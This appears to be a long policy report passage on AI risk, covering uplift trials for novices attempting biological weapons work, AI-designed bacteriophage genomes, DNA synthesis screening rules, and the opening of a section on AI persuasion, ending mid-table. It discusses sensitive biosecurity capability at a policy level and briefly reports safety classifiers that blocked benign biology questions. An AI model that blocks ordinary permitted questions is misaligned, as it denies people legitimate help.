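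The backlog of Glasswing findings shows that repairs are slow even when defenders have the tools. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for many patches at once, which would address decades of "technical debt", the problems that build up when maintenance is put off. The months before open models catch up are most useful to organisations that can install those patches within days.

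Old equipment is the hardest to protect. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for more than two years, several times longer than the four to seven months open models take to catch up. During those months, operators cannot replace all their old systems, but they can isolate them and rehearse working without them.

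## Whether AI helps novices towards biological weapons: exams, forecasts and laboratory trials

AISI can let a model attack a whole simulated company network and record whether it takes control. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, because success would be a crime and might start an epidemic, so researchers have to judge the danger from parts of the work, such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory exercises with harmless materials.

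Making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment, laboratory skill and weeks or months of trial and error, whereas in hacking a model can find a software flaw, write an exploit and run it on its own. AI might help at any stage, from the first idea through acquiring materials and production to release, but at most stages it can only give advice that a person must carry out. The main worry about chatbots is that they might let many more people do what only trained specialists can do now. (Models that design genomes and proteins raise a separate worry, that experts might make something new.) So the uplift a model gives people matters more here than its own exam score.

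### The first trials, in early 2024

RAND ran the first sizeable exercise, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams, most with three members, played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Some teams had a language model as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Each member could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The plans written with AI were not significantly better or worse than those written without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference, so a gap at least that large would appear nearly two times in three even if the models had no effect. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

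OpenAI published the second trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. The trial involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each broad stage of creating a threat. Experts marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

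With GPT-4, the average mark for accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but each of the four groups had about 25 people, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift.

OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used one that could refuse. The trial therefore can't show whether AI helped the experts more because they knew what to ask. RAND's teams also had to work around refusals, so both trials measured the models' safeguards along with their knowledge.

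Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither trial should count as conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to better experiments. The criticism was fair because a small trial that finds no significant effect may have missed a real one. Models have also become more capable since then. OpenAI's participants used a version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web or run code, while today's models do both as they work through long problems without supervision.

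### An exam that models passed years early

By early 2025 the models had overtaken specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to carry out laboratory methods and what has gone wrong when an experiment fails. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, of which 172 require interpreting an image. On the other 107, human experts scored 21.1 per cent.

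OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The questions tested troubleshooting knowledge, which was thought to be learned from colleagues and hard to look up. When models did worse than experts on such tests, developers could argue that the models had little to teach a novice. That argument no longer works, but high scores don't show whether a novice could use a model's advice.

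The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various milestones by early 2026.

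The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and about 14 per cent at the higher one. Most participants expected AI to reach that milestone after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, more than five years early. Langan Riekhof and Lin would call this a surprise of timing, but whether it was a strategic surprise depends on whether AI that scores this well changes what attackers can do.

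A later survey gives reason to doubt that experts really believed the 1.5 per cent figure. In the second half of 2025, after o3 had passed the milestone, the institute questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that this panel's median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because the panel was different and the question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Still, if people had thought the exam result raised the risk fivefold, the later estimate should have reflected some of that increase.

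The panel's estimates varied widely. A quarter of its members put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. No record of past AI-assisted epidemics exists to check these estimates against. They are most useful for showing what kind of evidence would change experts' minds, and the later survey asked about a laboratory experiment that was about to produce such evidence.

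### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment, which Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The group recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology turned off.

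The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks. Three of these, the "core tasks", together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

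| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the result that the researchers had chosen in advance as their main one. Five people finished all three core tasks with the internet alone, and four did so with AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' chances of success by about three quarters, but also with AI more than doubling them.

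So few people finished all three tasks that the result depended on a handful of participants. Anyone who produced the virus had already grown cells, so if success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, only 2 or 3 per cent of each group would have finished all three. About twice as many did, presumably because the same able or determined people succeeded at several tasks. The main result would have changed if one group had happened to include a couple more of these people.

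Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly every stage of the work. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it tells us more about the benefit, which appears modest and uncertain.

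The result surprised many experts, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Before the result came out, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' panel expected 12 per cent of people to finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

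The trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably, but it was large enough to reject the median forecast. If 27 per cent of the AI group had been able to finish, the expected number of finishers would have been about 21, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been about one in a million. Experts had expected the exam result to come later than it did, and then overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. They seem to have misjudged how closely exam performance is related to practical help.

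The results changed the forecasts only a little. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Forecasters also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat with newer models found that 25 per cent of novices finished with AI and 5 per cent without it, and the median was 0.7 per cent. They evidently thought other barriers would remain even if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory.

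### Why good advice on paper did not become success at the bench

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

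Similarly, in Active Site's laboratory trial, two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to look at, although a picture is often the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. People in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

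Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the background to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. They also point to tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words. Many people find this second explanation reassuring, because better text would not supply that skill. Sceptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism rely heavily on it, arguing that laboratory work depends on habits and tricks that no written protocol contains.

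A reanalysis published in November 2026 weakens that interpretation of the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on DNA assembly, the one task on which the AI group did worse. Participants first had to choose suitable materials and a suitable method, which required no manual skill.

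Much of the failure in the AI group came before the hands-on work, often from bad advice. The original analysis made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle, because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials and only 12 of them (about 21 per cent) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so up to 41 per cent of those who could have succeeded did so.

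The 41 per cent is probably too high. People who spotted the models' mistakes may also have been more skilled with their hands, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who went wrong might have failed later anyway. The finding still matters for prediction, because a new model can improve the advice people get but not their manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect.

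SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) challenges the idea of tacit knowledge more directly, arguing that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic competence is not rare. The paper accepts that the harder kinds of judgement are real barriers, but argues that the simplest dangerous projects may not require them.

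The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. Growing cells was thought to require practised skill, yet more than half the novices managed it with the internet alone, which supports Jia and colleagues. But only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the core tasks in roughly 150 hours, and even they did the parts separately, with the right materials on site and some steps simplified. An attacker working in secret would also lack the teachers and classmates who correct biology students. The need for tacit skill slows novices down, but it would be unwise to rely on it to stop a patient one.

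### People who already have some training

Novices need the most help, but people with a biology degree may be able to use it better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues this on the ground that even basic training lets people ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but their study was unlikely to detect a difference because nearly all the participants were beginners.

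The best evidence on how AI affects trained people's performance comes from planning exercises. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates who used AI earned 64 per cent of the marks for written plans, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the one OpenAI found two years earlier, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No published trial has measured how AI affects experts' work in a laboratory, where mistakes in a plan become apparent and an expert may know how to fix them.

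Companies' observations of actual misuse also suggest that trained users are a concern. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Such research often has legitimate purposes, so the cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. But a company that watched only for novices would miss trained scientists, who could do the most with its model.

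According to METR's account of the trial, experiments with experts are scarce because experts are harder to recruit than students, and a trial that asks them to design something new has no agreed definition of success. The work would also be more dangerous to publish.

### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. Its rules required them if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological or similar weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but its *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule it out.

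The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. With groups that small, one or two strong participants could shift the ratios considerably. The institute listed no such trial for six other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4 was by then 18 months old.

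OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter refusals as a precaution.

Critics of such decisions want evidence of real uplift first. Active Site's later results appear to support them, since models of the same generation as Opus 4 did not significantly improve novices' chances of finishing the laboratory work. Precaution also burdens people with no bad intentions. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 often interrupted questions about biology, including some from people asking about laboratory results or symptoms, and the company loosened them in August 2026. Its *Improving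 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut these interruptions by about 85 per cent, so Anthropic must have judged most of them unnecessary.

The main argument for acting early is timing. METR points out that safeguards take months to build and refine, while a company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while participants were still in the laboratory. A company that waited for a trial to show that AI helps novices would have no safeguards ready when the result arrived. The company can relax a precaution that turns out to be needless, as Anthropic did, so early safeguards on a closed model are sensible even when the chance of real danger is small.

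When a developer activates safeguards because it can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the activation is not evidence that the model is dangerous. Models now beat experts on most biology exams, so a developer that follows this rule will have to activate safeguards for almost every new frontier model. Governments therefore can't use these activations to tell which models have become more dangerous.

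Anthropic now separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones, which has a higher threshold and might require a model to stand in for rare experts. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised the higher threshold in August. In September the company reached much the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

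Doubt had been enough to trigger the stronger safeguards in 2025, but in 2026 Anthropic placed its models below the higher threshold while admitting it was less sure of this than before. That judgment may be right, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against. MCNAIR, an external reviewer of the September judgment, reported that, as far as it knew, the newest automated test for the higher threshold had first appeared in May, in Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8. It urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants, develop new ones with other organisations and let independent assessors judge the risk.

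Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an expanded programme through which biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos, the strongest version, instead of the more restricted Fable. If the checks on applicants are reliable, vetting suits the problem better than blocking every dangerous-sounding question, because trained people have the most legitimate uses for the model and could also gain the most from misusing it.

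### Trials every six months, and models that nobody can recall

METR proposes running large laboratory trials about twice a year, with several models at once, and using the results to check how informative the quicker tests are. Active Site's figures for people with the internet alone would make later results easier to interpret. If a new trial found that AI raised success at all three core tasks together by 15 percentage points, for example, officials could compare that with the 2025 result, when the group with AI did no better than the group without it. After seeing the first results, the forecasters on Parry and colleagues' panel expected much less, predicting that 7 per cent of novices would finish the core tasks with the AI of 2026 and 11 per cent with that of 2030. The same kind of panel had expected AI to succeed at the virology exam more than five years later than it did, which is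 some reason to doubt these forecasts.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared, and newer exam scores cannot replace one. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, places Beam among the best on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test. It also gives results from a test of Beam's knowledge of laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Neither test shows what a novice could do with the model's answers.

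METR's proposal depends on the developer being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial shows that the model helps novices. Developers can do this with a closed model, and the risk of waiting six months may be tolerable if few people are trying to misuse it. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before release, and no developer is known to have delayed a release for that purpose.

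The forecasts of how well safeguards would work depend on the same condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts estimated that the yearly risk of a large epidemic would be 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. They estimated that it would fall back to 0.4 per cent if governments required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and frontier models had strong protection against jailbreaks, which included keeping the models' parameters private. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. AISI has compared the model's hacking with that of Mythos 5, but nobody has published a trial of how much it helps novices in a laboratory.

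## AI-designed genomes and the screening of DNA orders

Chatbots might let more people attempt dangerous biology, while specialised biological models could extend what experts can make. These specialised models learn from DNA or proteins and can propose designs that nobody has found in nature. Biologists use them to look for medicines and vaccines, but *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) warns that they could also help someone develop new pathogens or get round existing countermeasures.

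Specialists disagree about which danger should take priority. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the research group GovAI, argues that specialised biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and probably need their own policy. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks the most immediate risk is that chatbots and open biological tools together lower the barriers to misuse. Both could be right, because the greater risk may also be further off.

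The two dangers are also starting to combine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, describes general-purpose agents that can already choose and run some biological tools. Someone who couldn't operate such a tool alone might get an agent to do it.

### What the models do

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, usually written as the letters A, C, G and T, and a genome is an organism's or a virus's full set of genetic instructions. A genome language model is trained on millions of genomes to predict each letter from the ones before it, much as a chatbot's model is trained to predict text. Because the patterns that evolution has left in DNA help with these predictions, the model learns many of them without being taught what a gene is. It can then generate a new sequence from a few opening letters.

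Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. A protein design model does the reverse, proposing chains that should fold into a shape, or stick to a molecule, that a scientist specifies.

AlphaFold was itself an enormous capability jump. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) report in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that accuracy on the most complex proteins in a regular structure-prediction contest rose from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, nobody would have matched AlphaFold's 2020 accuracy until the 2070s. The contest made the jump obvious because every team worked on the same proteins and the judges knew the answers. Few other abilities of biological models have a test like that.

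### Sixteen working viruses

Whole genomes are harder to design than proteins. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* explains that a protein is a single self-contained chain, while even the simplest genome has several genes and control elements that must work together, and one mutation can ruin it. There was little evidence that AI could design a genome until September 2025, when scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported the first working genomes designed by generative AI.

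King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI models to design genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The final version of their paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, appeared in *Science* in August 2026. Their template was ΦX174, a much-studied phage with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. They further trained two existing models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, on about 15,000 genomes from the same family of phages. The models then generated thousands of candidates, and the team used computer checks to choose 302.

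The team managed to build 285 of these genomes, and 16 (5.6 per cent) produced viruses that stopped the target bacteria from growing. Evo 1 generated 12 of the successful genomes and Evo 2 generated four, at similar success rates. How much a design differed from natural genomes mattered much more than which model generated it.

| Protein-changing mutations, compared with the nearest natural virus | Designs tested | Designs that worked | Success expected if the mutations were random |
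|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2.3% |
| 25 to 50 | 42 | 11 (26%) | 0.1% |
| 50 to 75 | 14 | 2 (14%) | Almost none |
| More than 75 | 224 | 0 | Almost none |

The last column uses the same kind of multiplication as the 32-step attack. In earlier experiments, about one in five mutations of this type killed ΦX174, so a virus with 17 random ones would survive about 2 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁷). The AI designs did far better, so the models had learned something about which changes a virus can tolerate. But random mutation is an easy standard to beat, because the models were trained on thousands of related viruses and could reuse variations that had already survived in nature. Still, 13 of the 16 genomes contained mutations that the team could not trace to any known natural sequence, so the models did more than copy.

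These were still variations on a known virus, 93 to 99 per cent identical to their closest natural relatives. Seven of the 16 also picked up small changes while the team was building or growing them, some of which turned out to be essential. The work needed a lot of expertise. None of six standard programs could find all 11 genes in the template, so the team wrote its own. An amateur with the same models would probably have failed, which fits the idea that these tools mostly help experts.

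King and colleagues also bred two strains of bacteria that resisted ΦX174. A mixture of the designed phages and the template overcame both strains within two rounds of growth, while a mixture of natural phages had failed after five. This ability could be valuable in medicine, because doctors want phages that can treat infections when antibiotics no longer work, but it would be alarming in a virus that infects people.

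Evo 2's developers had anticipated that worry and excluded from its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. King and colleagues report that this prevents the model, as originally trained, from designing such viruses. But Evo 2's weights are public, so its developers can't control what other people train it on later.

Designing a human pathogen would also be much harder. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that biological models could predict how a pathogen causes disease only to a limited extent. The phage team could test a design within hours on harmless bacteria, but nobody could test a design for a human pathogen so quickly or safely.

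Progress after the experiment seems to have been gradual. In its spring 2026 survey of biological AI tools, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, described steady, incremental improvement. CAS, a scientific information service, points out that as genomes get longer, the number of designs that scientists must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. If that continues, better models alone won't be enough to move from designing a small phage to designing a much larger virus.

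### Why governments may get less warning

Biological models often come from university laboratories, whereas the leading chatbots come from a few companies, some of which let government testers examine their models before release. The designed-virus paper has eight authors, and the versions of Evo they used had seven billion parameters, tiny by the standards of frontier models. A government that looked only for giant training runs would miss models of that size. Academic developers also have good reasons to publish their models, because other scientists need them to check and build on the results. Officials may therefore first hear of a new ability when they read the paper, by which time anyone can download the model.

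The best-known survey of the field is the Global Risk Index, produced by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 57 state-of-the-art tools by their potential for misuse. They rated 13 (23 per cent) red, meaning high concern, and another 15 (26 per cent) amber, which calls for case-by-case review. Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity. Vaccine designers want the same predictions, so a red rating is a weak argument for abolishing a tool, and it doesn't show that anyone could make a weapon with it. Because the index covered leading tools, the proportion of red ratings among all biological models may well be lower.

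Any such survey goes out of date quickly. RAND says that existing assessments are mostly static, that oversight is fragmented between countries and institutions, and that no global observatory tracks these tools. RAND is building one, and plans to have software search the web for new tools and a language model read their technical descriptions, so that experts can concentrate on the most worrying tools. The public would see summaries, trusted governments would get the details, and developers would get a calculator for estimating the risk of their own models.

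This should help governments notice a new tool sooner, but it is less likely to catch an ability that the developers did not describe, perhaps because they never tested for it. In a mild example from the phage experiment, King and colleagues designed their viruses for one strain of *E. coli*, but 15 of the 16 also infected a second. So did ΦX174 itself, although nobody had previously linked it to that strain.

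### The checkpoint between a design and a virus

An AI-designed genome is only text until somebody makes the DNA. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This synthesis screening doesn't depend on which model produced a design or whether a government has ever tested that model, so it can still work after a developer has released an open-weight model.

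DNA suppliers started screening orders voluntarily. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The procedure needs updating as design tools improve. Researchers who found a gap in the screening software told the suppliers, who fixed most of it before the researchers published their study in 2025.

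Coverage is the larger weakness, because a customer turned away by one company can try another. The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Some suppliers would still let a bad order through, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies and disclosures to make it hard for criminals to tell which ones. If suppliers report suspicious orders, every attempt would then carry a risk of being caught.

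### American, British and European rules

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, revised it in 2023, and then tied screening to research funding through an executive order (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The resulting framework came out in April 2024. In May 2025, a new order directed agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), and the replacement took 18 months.

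The White House finally issued its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening software by trying to defeat it. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

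It also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from commercial suppliers. A new machine must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This improves on the 2024 framework, which covered only the sale of the machines.

Scientists who spoke to *Science* welcomed the policy but criticised its gaps (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse, but points out that it binds only researchers with federal funding and leaves short pieces of DNA unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it does not apply to machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back but don't have to. She adds that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers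 the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

Only Congress can extend the rules to everyone, and a law would be harder for a later president to undo. A company that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do, which helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by researchers, national security experts and former White House officials, also called for compulsory screening and record keeping. Both chambers have bipartisan bills, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in 2027. NTI's preferred version would have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences too.

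Britain has taken a lighter approach. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is meant to reduce accidental and deliberate misuse while encouraging legitimate work. It is addressed to buyers as well as suppliers, but it is not legally binding, and a British supplier that ignores it faces no penalty comparable to the loss of federal funding.

The European Union is considering binding rules on screening, which the European Commission included in its proposed Biotech Act. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, national rules on products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens are inconsistent or missing. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the law as intended mainly to make European biotechnology more competitive. Screening is a small part of it, so the timing of the screening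 rules depends on arguments about the rest of the law. The Parliament and the member states must both agree. According to the Austrian Parliament's list of working papers, governments were still exchanging them in September 2026.

A supplier can ship DNA across borders, so the weakest national rules matter to everyone. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will want to keep selling to American customers. The November policy creates some of that pressure, but only for companies that want to sell to customers with federal grants.

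### Whether to restrict the data

Screening happens after someone has a design. Some proposals would act earlier by limiting access to the most sensitive biological data, so that fewer people could train a dangerous model. A RAND plan published in August 2026 recommends protecting certain datasets and tools as one of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that this is difficult because the same resources are behind some of the most exciting advances in medicine. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report also published in August, likewise treats biological data as needing its own governance, separate from that of AI tools and DNA orders.

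The case for controls on data is strongest where the data are new, expensive to produce and directly informative about what makes a pathogen dangerous. It is weaker for genome sequences that have been public for years, because copies are everywhere. Evo 2 offers some evidence that withholding data can limit what a model does, at least until someone trains it on more data.

Scientists who favour openness object that nobody can reliably separate dangerous data from useful data. Measurements that show how a virus might change also help people prepare vaccines and tests. In January 2020 researchers posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine developers began work within days. Requiring permission to use the genome might have delayed them. Openness also lets scientists check one another's results. Controls run by a few rich countries could exclude researchers in places where new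 diseases often appear, and a model trained without data on human viruses may be less useful for fighting them.

Managed access is an attempt at compromise. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that developers sort their models by risk, give different users different levels of access, and check that anyone who wants the riskiest tools has a legitimate purpose. A similar system could work for data. Managed access answers part of the objection, since a vaccine researcher could still use the tools. But a small university laboratory may have nobody to check applications, and it can't withdraw a model that it has already put online. Developers would therefore have to introduce these controls before publication, when they may not yet know what their model can do.

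## Persuasion experiments and the question of a jump in social manipulation

A supplier can screen a DNA order before anyone makes the virus, but nobody can check every persuasive message before someone reads it. Persuasion is also legal, and charities, advertisers and politicians all practise it. A model that persuades well isn't dangerous in the way that a working exploit is, because the danger depends on who uses the model, on whom and for what.

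The term "AI persuasion" covers three abilities. A model may change one person's mind in a conversation. Someone may use models to run many coordinated accounts, so that an opinion reaches more people or looks more popular than it is. A criminal or spy may use a model to manipulate a chosen target, perhaps for money or a password. AI could get better at one of these without getting better at the others, since a fraudster with a convincing fake voice may need no arguments, and a network of fake accounts may rely more on quantity than eloquence. Researchers have studied conversations in detail but know much less about coordinated accounts and fraud.

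### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers usually begin a trial by asking people how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement. The rest, the control group, have a neutral conversation or none. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the chatbot group averages 62 and the control group 50, the persuasive effect is 12 points. That could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

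Results from different trials are hard to compare because researchers use different scales, and the effect of the same conversations can be expressed in several ways. In one 2026 experiment, a single conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread), which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 per cent of the distance from one end to the other. On one of the questions in that experiment, the share of people on the chatbot's side rose by 21 percentage points.

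### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the average effect across all the versions they tested was 9.4 points. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

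| What changed | Gain in persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
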